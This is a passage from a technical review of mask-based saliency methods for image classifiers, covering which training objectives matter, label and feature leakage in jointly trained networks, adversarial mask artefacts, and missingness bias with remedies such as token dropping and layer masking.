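Other recent masking models leave the classifier fixed, so each is tied to one classifier's behaviour. *P-TAME* (2025) uses a second, frozen classifier to supply features for the mask, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the one it explains. *EXP-CAM* (2025) trains a U-Net to produce masks of zeros and ones that preserve the classifier's internal activations as well as its output, and applies this method to a vision transformer as well as convolutional networks. Both look for a region to keep, and as *P-TAME* points out, a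 model trained only to preserve the answer could keep the entire image, so the loss needs further terms to prevent this.

### Which parts of the method matter

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) changed one part of the method at a time. Their masking model has only two layers. It takes as input the internal activations of the ResNet50 it explains, but no class label. They tried three objectives, alone and in combination. One is to preserve the prediction when only the region is visible. The other two are to destroy it when the region is removed, either by lowering the probability of the class or by raising the entropy of the prediction.

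The table gives the localisation error in per cent on 50,000 images held out from training. In the last column, the classifier also trains on masked images, as in Żołna and colleagues' method.

| Objective | Fixed classifier | Classifier also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy (raise entropy) | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| Destroy (lower class probability) | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| Preserve | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Preserve and raise entropy | 35.7 | 33.4 |
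| Preserve and lower class probability | 38.0 | 33.8 |

Combining a preserving and a destroying objective worked best in both columns, which supports Dabkowski and Gal's choice. With a fixed classifier, raising the entropy gave localisation errors as low as preserving the answer did, and lowering the class probability gave only slightly higher ones. These results don't match Phang and colleagues' statement that the two destroying objectives on their own did "extremely poorly".

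Żołna and colleagues got very poor results from destroying objectives with a fixed ResNet50, with errors of 53.5% for entropy and 75.9% for class probability. The smoothness penalty may explain much of the difference from Phang and colleagues' results. Żołna and colleagues penalised only the size of the region, while Phang and colleagues tried many weights for size and smoothness and kept the combination with the lowest localisation error. The best smoothness weights for the two destroying objectives were 0.01 and 0.05 with a fixed classifier, and 0 and 0.001 when the classifier was also trained. A purely destroying objective can therefore give usable masks for a fixed classifier, but it seems to need a strong smoothness penalty, and Phang and colleagues chose the weight of that penalty using boxes that people had drawn.

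Region size also varied with the objective. With a fixed classifier, the region covered an average of 58% of the image for entropy, 34% for class probability and 11% for preservation. The weights on size differed too, so the gap may not be due to the objectives alone, but it fits the earlier evidence that a sufficient region can be much smaller than a destroying one.

Filling the removed region with plausible content did not improve localisation much. With a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% without infilling, 36.2% with a blurred fill, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two generative networks. One of these networks had learned to fill only rectangular holes, so it was poorly suited to irregular masks.

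The masking model also needs little of the classifier's internal information and few examples. With a fixed classifier, a masking model that read only the last two of the classifier's five groups of layers had almost the same error as one that read all five (36.1% against 35.7%), while one that read only the first group had an error of 48.2%. When the classifier was trained too, ten images from each of the 1,000 classes were enough for an error of 38.5% on the official validation set, compared with 35.8% after full training. A masking model can therefore need much less initial training, at least when it can read the classifier's activations.

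Phang and colleagues' best fixed-classifier model had an error of 39.7% on the official validation set, higher than Dabkowski and Gal's 36.7% for the same type of classifier. Phang and colleagues point out that Dabkowski and Gal's model, unlike their own, received the true class of each image.

### Labels hidden in the mask

When two networks train together with the same aim, the mask can come to encode the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods in which a selector network chooses the pixels to keep and a predictor network classifies the masked image. Training rewards both networks for correct answers from as few pixels as possible.

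Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with pictures of cats and dogs. The selector receives the whole picture, so it can determine the class itself. It then keeps one pixel, in the left half for a cat and in the right half for a dog. The predictor only has to detect which side the pixel is on, so it can be perfectly accurate with a one-pixel region, even if that pixel shows only background.

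Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the best solution under fairly mild conditions. If the image determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and each extra pixel adds to the penalty, the optimal selector never keeps more than one pixel. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a code for the ten digits needs only ten of them.

Jethani and colleagues found that an existing method, L2X, behaved in this way when they trained it to keep a single pixel. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. To check whether the chosen pixels were informative, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels removed. Given the pixels that L2X had chosen, EVAL-X identified only 11.4% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing.

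REAL-X addresses this problem by training its predictor the same way as EVAL-X. Each pixel has an even chance of being visible, whatever the image shows, so the mask carries no information about the class and the predictor has no code to learn. The selector then learns to choose a small set of pixels from which this predictor gives the right answer. REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. INVASE, another method that trains both networks together, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

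Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the regions that four methods had chosen on 50 chest X-rays, by whether the regions showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

Dabkowski and Gal's masking model can't establish a new code of this kind, because the classifier is fixed and never learns from the masks. Jethani and colleagues criticise the model because the classifier has to classify masked images unlike any it was trained on. In Żołna and colleagues' method, the classifier learns from the masks, but the masking model is trained to make it uncertain, so a code that helped the classifier would work against that training.

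A mask can also reveal the label because the method was given it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation made with the true label can predict that label better than the full input does, by leaving out evidence for other classes. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a ball, its true label is "ball", and the classifier predicts "dog". A masking model given the label "ball" can mark only the ball, which the classifier then recognises with confidence. Although the region does contain evidence for "ball", it makes the classifier seem more certain of the right answer than it was on the full photograph. Dabkowski and Gal supplied the true class in their tests, so their saliency scores may benefit from this. Supplying the classifier's predicted class instead avoids the problem.

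Random masks don't prevent every kind of hidden information. Puli and colleagues describe a case with three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ nine times out of ten, and when $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ nine times out of ten. A selector that may keep only one input can choose $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ otherwise, which reveals the value of $c$ even though the explanation never includes $c$.

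EVAL-X still scores this selector higher than one that always shows $c$. When only $a$ is visible, a predictor trained on random masks assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label matching $a$, because it has no information about whether $a$ or $b$ matters. The label matches the input this selector shows 90% of the time, so the average log-probability is $0.9 \log 0.7 + 0.1 \log 0.3$, or −0.44. If only $c$ is visible, the predictor can do no better than $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. REAL-X optimises the same kind of score, so it too may hide an input like $c$ when the region has to be very small. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) calls this feature leakage, to distinguish it from label leakage, and finds no earlier method guaranteed to avoid such misleading selections.

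In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) trace leakage in jointly trained networks to the fixed value that replaces removed inputs. In their test data, the sign of one input determines which of the others matter, so a correct explanation always includes that input. If removed inputs become zero, the selector can remove it whenever it is positive, and the predictor can learn to treat zero as "positive". The explanation then omits this input half the time without reducing accuracy. This is close to what they observed with INVASE, which marked the input as important in about 51% of cases.

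Their method replaces each removed value with a random draw from the values that input takes in the data, which makes missing inputs much harder for the predictor to detect. It marked the important input in 100% of cases in the median run, as did REAL-X. Unlike REAL-X, it can train both networks together, so the predictor doesn't have to learn to handle every possible combination of missing inputs. The method is guaranteed to prevent leakage only if the mask consists of zeros and ones and the random values are consistent with the remaining inputs. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues allow intermediate mask values and draw each replacement independently. They found no leakage even with strongly correlated inputs, but tested the method on tables of numbers and handwritten digits, not on photographs.

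## Masks that fool the model instead of removing evidence

A mask can stop a classifier from recognising an object without hiding the object. A search that can set every mask value freely often finds a pattern that does this. Such a pattern is an artefact. It changes the output through the mask itself or its edges, not by removing the evidence the model normally uses.

Fong and Vedaldi published two examples from GoogLeNet. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the picture. In another photograph, the search put sharp marks in the sky when it could have removed a pole. The sky mask used a constant colour as its baseline and the same penalty weights for size and smoothness as their standard method, so those penalties alone didn't prevent the artefact. For the cup, the search combined a constant colour, noise and blur,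 which didn't prevent the swirls either, though the penalties were ten times weaker.

Dabkowski and Gal give a subtler example. Their classifier labelled a photograph "tabby cat" with high confidence. They then multiplied the photograph by an optimised mask, which changed it so little that a person would barely notice, and the classifier no longer gave that label. The whole cat is still visible, so the mask can't show which part of the cat the classifier needs.

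### How removing 1% of an image can destroy a score

Suppose a classifier's score is a sum of contributions from 50,000 pixels, about as many as in a 224 by 224 image. Half the pixels contribute +0.01 each and the other half −0.0098 each. The positive contributions add up to 250 and the negative ones to −245, so the score is 5. The baseline is black, and fading a pixel by some percentage shrinks its contribution by the same percentage. The table compares three edits that have the same size penalty.

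| Edit | Area removed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fade all 25,000 positive pixels by 2% | 1% | 0 |
| Delete 500 scattered positive pixels | 1% | 0 |
| Delete a compact block of 500 pixels, half of them positive | 1% | 4.95 |

The faint fade resembles the tabby cat mask. Requiring every mask value to be 0 or 1 rules out the fade but not the scattered deletion, which uses only zeros and ones and fools the model just as well. The search therefore also needs a restriction on the shape of the region.

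Both artefacts work because the score is a small difference between two large totals. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples in a similar way: many tiny changes add up because they all push the score in the same direction. A mask is more limited than an ordinary adversarial change because it can only move a pixel towards the baseline. But in this example, half the pixels lower the score when moved that way, which is more than enough to fool the model.

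The scattered pixels must be carefully chosen. Deleting 500 random pixels would lower the score by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a drop of 5 would almost never happen by chance. This is why an occlusion test with a sliding square rarely runs into the problem, while an optimiser easily does.

### Destroying an answer is easier than preserving one

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang and colleagues compared masks that destroy an answer with masks that preserve it. They saw more artefacts in the destroying masks, especially when they filled the removed region with the average colour. They suspect that destroying an answer is easier, because an ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes and raising the score of any one of them lowers the probability of the original.

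A search for a mask that changes the prediction can succeed by raising the score of whichever rival class is easiest to raise, even if the original class's score stays the same. Preserving the prediction requires keeping the original class ahead of all 999 rivals.

Chang and colleagues used the preserving objective for the rest of their experiments. They based their comparison on example images and did not count artefacts, but the explanation is plausible.

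Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi tracked the class score before softmax, which a mask can't lower by raising a rival class's score. A mask can still fool the model, as in the linear example, where the class's own score falls to zero even though there are no rival classes.

Preserving masks can have artefacts too. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a preserving mask with no smoothness constraint that turned a photograph of a barn into scattered pixels forming an artificial barn. The classifier recognised the artificial barn, but this doesn't explain how it recognised the photograph. This risk was one reason Fong and Vedaldi preferred destroying masks in 2017.

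### Jitter, smoothness and coarse masks

The linear example also shows how much protection each early defence gives. Suppose the positive and negative pixels are scattered at random. If the mask that deletes 500 chosen pixels moves one pixel to the side, it covers an essentially random set, and the score drops by only about 0.05. Fong and Vedaldi's jitter uses this fact by applying small random shifts between the mask and the image.

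But a search that includes jitter can find mask positions that work well on average across the shifts. Shifts of 0 to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically give 16 combinations. Some mask positions cover a positive pixel in at least 12 of them, and removing the best 830 or so is enough to bring the average score to zero. The table compares this with masks that use one value for each square of pixels.

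| Type of mask | Area needed to bring the score to 0 |
|---|---|
| One value per pixel | 1% |
| One value per pixel, with 16 shifts | 1.7% |
| One value per square of 8 by 8 pixels | about 3.6% |
| One value per square of 32 by 32 pixels | about 18% |

Coarse masks help more than jitter because positive and negative pixels mostly cancel out within each square. But a mask of 8 by 8 squares, the size Fong and Vedaldi used, still needs to cover less than 4% of the image. These percentages are only illustrative, because real networks aren't linear and neighbouring pixels in photographs aren't independent.

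Dabkowski and Gal's squared form of the total-variation penalty is 2,000 for 500 isolated deleted pixels, because each has four edges, but only 90 for a compact block of 20 by 25 pixels. The penalty therefore works well against scattered deletions. It does almost nothing against the 2% fade, where about 50,000 pairs of neighbours differ by 0.02 and their squared differences add up to only 20, less than for the compact block.

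A smoothness penalty and near-binary values each prevent an artefact that the other allows, so some later methods use both. *EXP-CAM*, from 2025, combines much the same precautions as were used in 2017. It penalises $|m - m^2|$, which is zero when a mask value is 0 or 1 and largest halfway between, adds a total-variation penalty, and fills the removed region with random noise.

All of these remedies lose some detail. Fong and Vedaldi's masks missed very small objects, which they attributed to their size and smoothness penalties. Chang and colleagues found that a stronger total variation penalty reduced artefacts further but could also erase parts of the real signal. They chose a grid of 56 by 56 cells as a compromise between keeping detail and removing artefacts.

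Kolek and colleagues point out that, for larger objects too, the pattern a classifier uses often lies on top of or right beside patterns it ignores, so a smooth mask has to keep or remove them together. In one of their photographs, a child is playing a harp, and the strings and the child are too close together for a smooth mask to separate them.

### Blurring and random baselines

Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline also makes fine artefacts much harder to produce, because the mask can only blur some places more than others. If the baseline is a constant colour or noise, the mask can create sharp contrasts that weren't in the photograph.

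Blurring also leaves more of the original evidence behind. Dabkowski and Gal mention seashores and mountains, whose mostly broad shapes and gradual changes survive blurring. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) measured how uncertain networks were about fully edited images, using entropy, which can be at most 6.91 with 1,000 classes. ResNet50 had an average entropy of 0.67 on ordinary photographs, 3.22 on heavily blurred ones and 5.09 on a uniform grey image. AlexNet and VGG16 were also less certain about the grey image than about blurred photographs, while GoogLeNet was almost equally uncertain about both.

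Filling the masked region with a random colour and added noise means that an artefact that relies on one particular colour no longer works reliably. But when Chang and colleagues tested the 2017 search, random colours produced odd lines away from the object, and blurring produced small stray patches and pixels. Dabkowski and Gal also didn't expect random baselines to be enough, and recommended adding a smoothness penalty or using a coarse mask.

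### Filtering the gradient

Wagner and colleagues wanted to keep a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel, without any smoothing. Their method, FGVis, restricts what the edited image may do inside the network. A neuron may be active on the edited image only if it was active on the original, and no more strongly. In a network whose activations are never negative, the rule is

$$0 \leq h_i(\tilde{x}) \leq h_i(x)$$

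where $h_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the original image and $h_i(\tilde{x})$ its activation on the edited one. If a neuron that detects vertical edges has an activation of 3 at some place in the original, it may have any value from 0 to 3 after the edit. If it was 0, it should stay at 0, so the mask can't gain anything by drawing a new edge there.

FGVis enforces this without changing the network. The image passes through as usual, but during backpropagation FGVis blocks the gradient at every neuron whose activation is outside its permitted range. The search then can't follow gradients through that neuron, which makes violations less likely but still possible.

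To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues tried to produce evidence for something that wasn't there. They took 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified with at least 99.5% confidence. For each image, they chose the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The search started with everything removed and restored parts of the image to make the network predict that class. Without the filter, it succeeded on every image for all four networks. In one case, the network predicted "limousine" with a probability of 1 from a few faint structures in a photograph of a lizard. With the filter, the success rate was 0.2% for VGG16 and zero for AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet.

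This is strong evidence that the filter stops a mask from making the model predict an absent class. It is weaker evidence about destroying regions, because the test didn't involve removing a class that was present. The rule limits how active a neuron can become, but a mask can still reduce the activity of selected neurons that support the class. The rule also has no effect in the linear example, which has no hidden neurons.

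FGVis had much better deletion scores than the methods Wagner and colleagues compared it with. On ResNet50, the average class probability during removal was 0.064 for FGVis and 0.108 for RISE, the next best method. But a good score doesn't show whether the deletions removed evidence or created artefacts. In the linear example, deleting scattered positive pixels would give an excellent score.

An experiment with retinal photographs is more convincing. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease, then used destroying masks to locate damage in 89 photographs that experts had marked. When detections had to overlap the experts' marks by 50%, their method, FGVis, detected small red dots with a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 50% for an earlier method with coarser maps. Scattered artefacts would be unlikely to land on such small spots. The coarser method did better on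 the other three kinds of damage, by 2 to 12 percentage points, so the extra detail helped mainly with the smallest targets.

Wagner and colleagues also found that their destroying masks marked fewer pixels than their preserving ones. They suggest that a small change is often enough to switch the prediction from one breed of dog to another. A mask that can select any individual pixels can also destroy an answer by removing thin edges while leaving most of the object, and it is hard to say whether that counts as removing the evidence.

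The filter needs access to every layer of the network, and it may need added protection on newer designs. *HyenaPixel* (2024) applies FGVis to networks that include transformers, and also adds noise to the input and normalises the gradients to provide that protection. The resulting maps were smoother and denser than those for older convolutional networks. For networks with attention, the mechanism that lets transformers combine information from distant parts of an image, the maps also marked areas with little detail, such as the roof of a house. The maps alone can't show whether those networks use the roof.

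### Masking wavelets and shearlets

Masking something other than pixels can also avoid artificial edges. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes. Any image is a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by a number called a coefficient. Their method, CartoonX, gives each coefficient a mask value and looks for a small set of coefficients that preserves the classifier's output when the rest are replaced with random noise.

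CartoonX penalises every wavelet coefficient it keeps. A few large wavelets can cover a wide area with smooth colour, but sharp edges and fine textures need many small ones, so keeping detail adds more to the penalty. If a detail is still there at the end, the classification probably depends on it. In a photograph of a basketball game, CartoonX blurred the crowd and kept the player and the basket, so the network could recognise basketball without a clear view of the crowd.

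The result is a simplified picture that can be difficult to interpret. A network had labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX version the man seems to be holding a baby. Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates the pose with babies and babies with diapers. This may be right, but the search was for a picture that the network would label "diaper", so the blurring itself may have made the dog look like a baby. A separate edit, like the one that confirmed the role of the spoon in the chocolate sauce photograph, could help distinguish these possibilities. CartoonX also produced some pictures that nobody could interpret.

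Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues introduced ShearletX a year later. It replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are stretched out and point in many directions, so it needs fewer of them to represent a long edge. It also penalises the total brightness that remains in the picture, which removes the blurry areas that CartoonX tends to leave.

Kolek and colleagues proved that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges in a continuous image, one with unlimited resolution. As the shearlets become finer, their coefficients shrink very quickly where the image is smooth and much more slowly at an edge. A mask value between 0 and 1 can't make a coefficient larger, so it can't turn the fast decline of a smooth area into the slow decline of an edge. A pixel mask can create an edge, for example by keeping one pixel in a plain white sky and setting its neighbour to black.

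Real images have a limited number of pixels, so Kolek and colleagues also measured artificial edges directly. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels in the masked image that weren't edges in the original, divided by the number in the original. If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and masking creates 100 new ones, the score is 0.05. On 500 ImageNet images, pixel masks without smoothing had extremely high scores, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's smooth masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored slightly higher than the smooth masks but far lower than the unsmoothed ones.

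They also scored each mask by dividing the share of the class probability it preserved by the share of the image's information it kept. ShearletX beat the smooth masks on all three versions of this score. But the unsmoothed pixel masks came first on the version that measures information by entropy, despite their artificial edges. A test that only rewards small regions with a large effect can therefore favour masks with artefacts.

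The proof applies only to the final picture. During the search, the classifier receives an image in which noise replaces the removed coefficients, and noise can contain edges. The hallucination score counts only visible edges, so it would also miss a fade as faint as the one in the tabby cat photograph.

Both methods look for a sufficient part of the image, and the protection wouldn't fully carry over to a search for a destroying region. A score that is linear in the pixels is also linear in the shearlet coefficients. If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, slightly fading every coefficient that contributes positively destroys the score without creating any new edges.

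ShearletX is also slow. For a 256 by 256 image it has about 3.2 million mask values, 49 per pixel. On a small network it took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for the smooth masks and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. CartoonX took 45 seconds in its own test on the same kind of network. Both methods need the classifier's gradients, so they don't work on a model that only returns its predictions.

### Is an artefact a true fact about the model?

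The classifier really does stop predicting "tabby cat" when the photograph changes in that way, so one could argue that none of these masks is wrong. Fong and Vedaldi agree that artefacts are informative, because they explain part of the network's behaviour. But they wanted to know how the network behaves under normal conditions, where images with such artefacts almost never occur.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. In the linear example, the 500 scattered pixels really are a smallest destroying region, since each one contributed to the score and no smaller set would be enough. A smoothness constraint therefore changes what the optimiser is looking for, from the smallest destroying region to the smallest one of a certain shape, and the person who sets the constraint decides which shapes count.

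The question is still worth changing, because any 500 of the 25,000 positive pixels would destroy the score equally well, so we learn almost nothing about where the evidence is from the ones the search returns. An explanation should also predict more than the effect of the single edit that produced it. If the region matters, removing it should still have a large effect when the mask shifts slightly or the baseline changes. The cup's swirls help us judge whether an attacker could fool GoogLeNet, but they are of little use for understanding how it recognises cups.

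A finely detailed mask can still reflect evidence the model uses. FGVis has separate mask values for red, green and blue, so it can suggest that a colour matters, which a coarse mask with one value for all three can't. Its preserving masks for school buses kept mostly yellow, while those for minivans often didn't keep the original colour. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of whole photographs. Only 8.3% of the school buses that VGG16 had recognised kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The sample was small, with 42 school buses and 21 minivans, but this second experiment used no mask, so a mask artefact can't explain the result.

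### Models that are harder to fool

If artefacts work because of a weakness in the classifier, one remedy is to remove that weakness. Adversarial training adds small changes, chosen to cause errors, to the training images so that the model learns to give the right answer anyway. In the linear example, a more robust model's score would still be 5, but it might be the sum of +6 and −1 instead of +250 and −245. Bringing the score to zero would then require fading the positive pixels by 83%, which is plainly visible and close to removing the evidence.

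Research on real networks is consistent with this. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that robust networks need larger changes to switch class, and that their gradient maps show the structure of the image more clearly. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), changes that fool an ordinary ResNet50 look like noise, while those that fool an adversarially trained one tend to show recognisable features of the wrong class. A person should therefore find it easier to spot an artefact in a robust model.

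Most of this evidence comes from gradient maps, not masks. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), a preliminary study of skin lesions, is an exception. It reports sharper gradient maps and also positive results for methods that edit the image, but it shows cases where the maps of robust models failed.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes gradient maps sharper and sparser, but finds that it can also make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored the stability and kept most of the sparsity. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that the benefit of adversarial training is largely specific to images. In other kinds of data, robust features often don't match patterns people can recognise,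 and the training can make explanations less faithful.

Adversarial training also produces a different model, and a clean mask for that model doesn't explain why the original gave its answer. This remedy therefore helps only people who can replace the classifier.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train a network to output a small sufficient set of inputs along with its prediction. In one version, an adversarial attack chooses the values of all the other inputs within a certain range during training, and the network learns to give the same answer regardless. If it succeeds, the set is enough to preserve the prediction even when the rest of the image contains the most harmful pattern the attack could find, though a stronger attack might find a worse one. The method doesn't look for destroying regions.

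## Masked images the model was never trained on

A mask can mislead even if it was not found by optimisation. If someone blacks out part of a photograph by hand and the class score falls, the cause may be missingness bias rather than lost evidence. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and measured how large the bias can be.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

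Jain and colleagues divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches one after another. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S.

As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It labelled one photograph of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled the same photograph "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug". By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones.

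The model's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were masked first. Lost evidence probably doesn't explain this, although a saliency map set the order, and such a map is only a rough guide to what the network uses.

The drift also appeared with other convolutional networks, with superpixels and with other fillings, but was weaker when the patches were very large. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave similar results, so making a classifier harder to fool doesn't solve this problem.

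Figures in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) suggest that the pattern of holes causes much of the loss in accuracy. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent, averaged as patches are removed, from none to all. Layer masking, explained below, is the paper's method for keeping the holes out of the network's calculations.

| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
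|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 | 24.0 | 57.7 |
| Most salient first | 34.0 | 37.4 | 48.4 |
| Least salient first | 58.2 | 62.1 | 70.3 |

When removed patches were replaced with black or grey, removing them at random did more harm than removing the most salient ones first. It should do less, because important patches stay visible for longer. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches tend to lie together and leave one large hole. With layer masking, random removal did less harm, as expected.

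The effect of the mask itself can distort a destroying region. Suppose a model scores "flatworm" 6 points above "crossword puzzle", and each of four patches showing the worm contributes 1.5 of those points. If black patches had no effect on the scores beyond hiding the worm, the smallest destroying region would be those four patches. Now suppose each black patch also adds 0.5 points to "crossword puzzle", wherever it is placed. Masking three worm patches removes 4.5 points from "flatworm" and adds 1.5 to "crossword puzzle", which reduces the lead to zero, so the region leaves out the fourth patch. Masking twelve patches of empty background would also reduce the lead to zero, though they contain no evidence for the worm.

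### Explanations no better than random

One way to test an explanation is to remove the patches it ranks highest and count how many predictions change. Jain and colleagues did this with four explanations for each network. Three came from LIME, applied to the network itself, to a copy trained from a different random start, and to the other type of network. The fourth was a random ranking.

On ResNet-50, all four explanations changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the network's own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by the explanation from its copy, and the other two had little effect.

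Jain and colleagues also tried Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks on ResNet-50, with one value per patch and black as the baseline. These did no better than random either, but that doesn't prove the masks contained no information about the network. The damage from the black patches may have hidden any difference between good and bad explanations, so this test on an ordinary ResNet-50 can't show that an optimised region is better than a random one. Fong and Vedaldi had used blur, which Jain and colleagues found less harmful than a fixed colour, though some bias remained.

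Jain and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training new networks on images with half the patches missing at random. The new ResNet-50 kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and its own LIME explanation now did better than the other three. The transformer behaved much as before, so it hadn't needed the extra training.

For ResNet-50, this took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. As with adversarial training, the result is a different network from the one that needed explaining. The same objection applies to remove-and-retrain, a test of saliency maps that trains new models on edited images.

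### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The layers that follow accept any number of tokens, so deleting a patch's token removes the patch without anything having to fill the gap. The other tokens keep their original positions. A convolutional network can't drop a patch this way because its filters slide over a complete grid.

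Token dropping removes whole patches, so if the region covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token and remove slightly more than intended. They also couldn't use token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's gradient search, which needs mask values between 0 and 1.

A step-by-step search avoids this difficulty. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) describes one for a transformer that detects polyps, small growths on the lining of an organ such as the bowel. The search discards important tokens until the prediction changes from positive to negative, so the discarded tokens form a destroying region, though not necessarily the smallest.

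Dropping tokens only partly explains the transformer's good results. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too, it was much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one token at a time to test whether a transformer relies on the object or its surroundings. They argue that the shortened input stays within the model's "natural input space". Their evidence is Jain and colleagues' study and example images, including a partly masked panda that ResNet-50 labelled "soccer ball" while transformers still recognised it.

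The claim is most plausible for their own use, which removes only one of 196 tokens. A destroying region may cover a third of the image, and a transformer trained only on full sets of 196 tokens has never had to classify an image with that many missing. The positions of the remaining tokens also show where the gap is, so a transformer could in principle still respond to the gap's outline.

Kang and colleagues also compared token dropping with adding noise to either the object or its surroundings. On 4,375 images, the two approaches agreed on whether the model relied more on the surroundings than on the object in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. The comparison doesn't show which approach was right when they disagreed, but the choice between them affected the conclusion for many images.

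Larger models that answer questions about pictures provide a harder test. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) removed a howler monkey from a photograph and asked one such model, Qwen2-VL, whether anything was wrong with the image. When they blacked out the monkey, the model answered that an animal's silhouette seemed to be floating in the air. When they dropped the monkey's tokens instead, the model described branches and leaves and reported nothing unusual.

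They then removed objects from many photographs and asked three models whether the object was present. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrongly "yes" for the photographs with the strongest and the weakest signs of a feature that often appears with the object, such as tree branches with a monkey.

| Model | Tokens dropped, strong signs | Tokens dropped, weak signs | Black mask, strong signs | Black mask, weak signs |
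|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.2 | 37.2 | 53.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 40.5 | 31.3 |

Token dropping clearly reduced the errors for Llama-3.2, made little difference for Qwen2-VL and increased them for LLaVA-1.6. Hosseini and colleagues think the error rates are so high because both kinds of edited image are out-of-distribution. On randomly chosen, unedited photographs without the object, the three models wrongly answered "yes" only 1% to 2% of the time. The gap doesn't measure missingness bias, because those photographs showed different things and the rest of an edited photograph may still suggest the missing object. But these results don't support the idea that dropping tokens removes the bias from every transformer.

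They also show that the bias can work in the opposite direction from the crossword puzzles. If a model still predicts "monkey" after every monkey token has been removed, a search for a destroying region will go on to remove branches and leaves.

### Masking every layer

Convolutional networks need a different solution, because a grey or black square affects every layer. The first layer's filters respond strongly to its edges, and later layers build on those responses. Layer masking removes the hole again at each layer. Balasubramanian and Feizi pass the mask through the network alongside the image, and at each layer with a sliding filter they take these steps:

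1. Set everything inside the hole to zero.
2. Fill a strip along the inside edge of the hole, at least as wide as the filter. Each empty cell gets the average of its filled neighbours, starting at the edge and working inwards.
3. Apply the filter.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell.

Near the end, the network normally averages its responses over the whole grid, but layer masking averages over only the visible cells. If 60% of the cells are visible and each has the value 2, an ordinary average that counts the masked cells as zeros would be 1.2, while the average over the visible cells is 2.

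Without retraining, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet images correctly when half the patches were missing at random. Layer masking also works on single pixels, so the region can follow an object's outline more closely than with token dropping.

Nearly all of layer masking's improvement over grey patches came from the second step, which continues the surrounding values smoothly into the hole. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and ordering the patches, accuracy was 56.0% with layer masking and 44.0% with grey patches. When Balasubramanian and Feizi left the strip at zero, it was 45.0%. The hidden pixels don't influence the output, but the network still processes made-up values along the edge.

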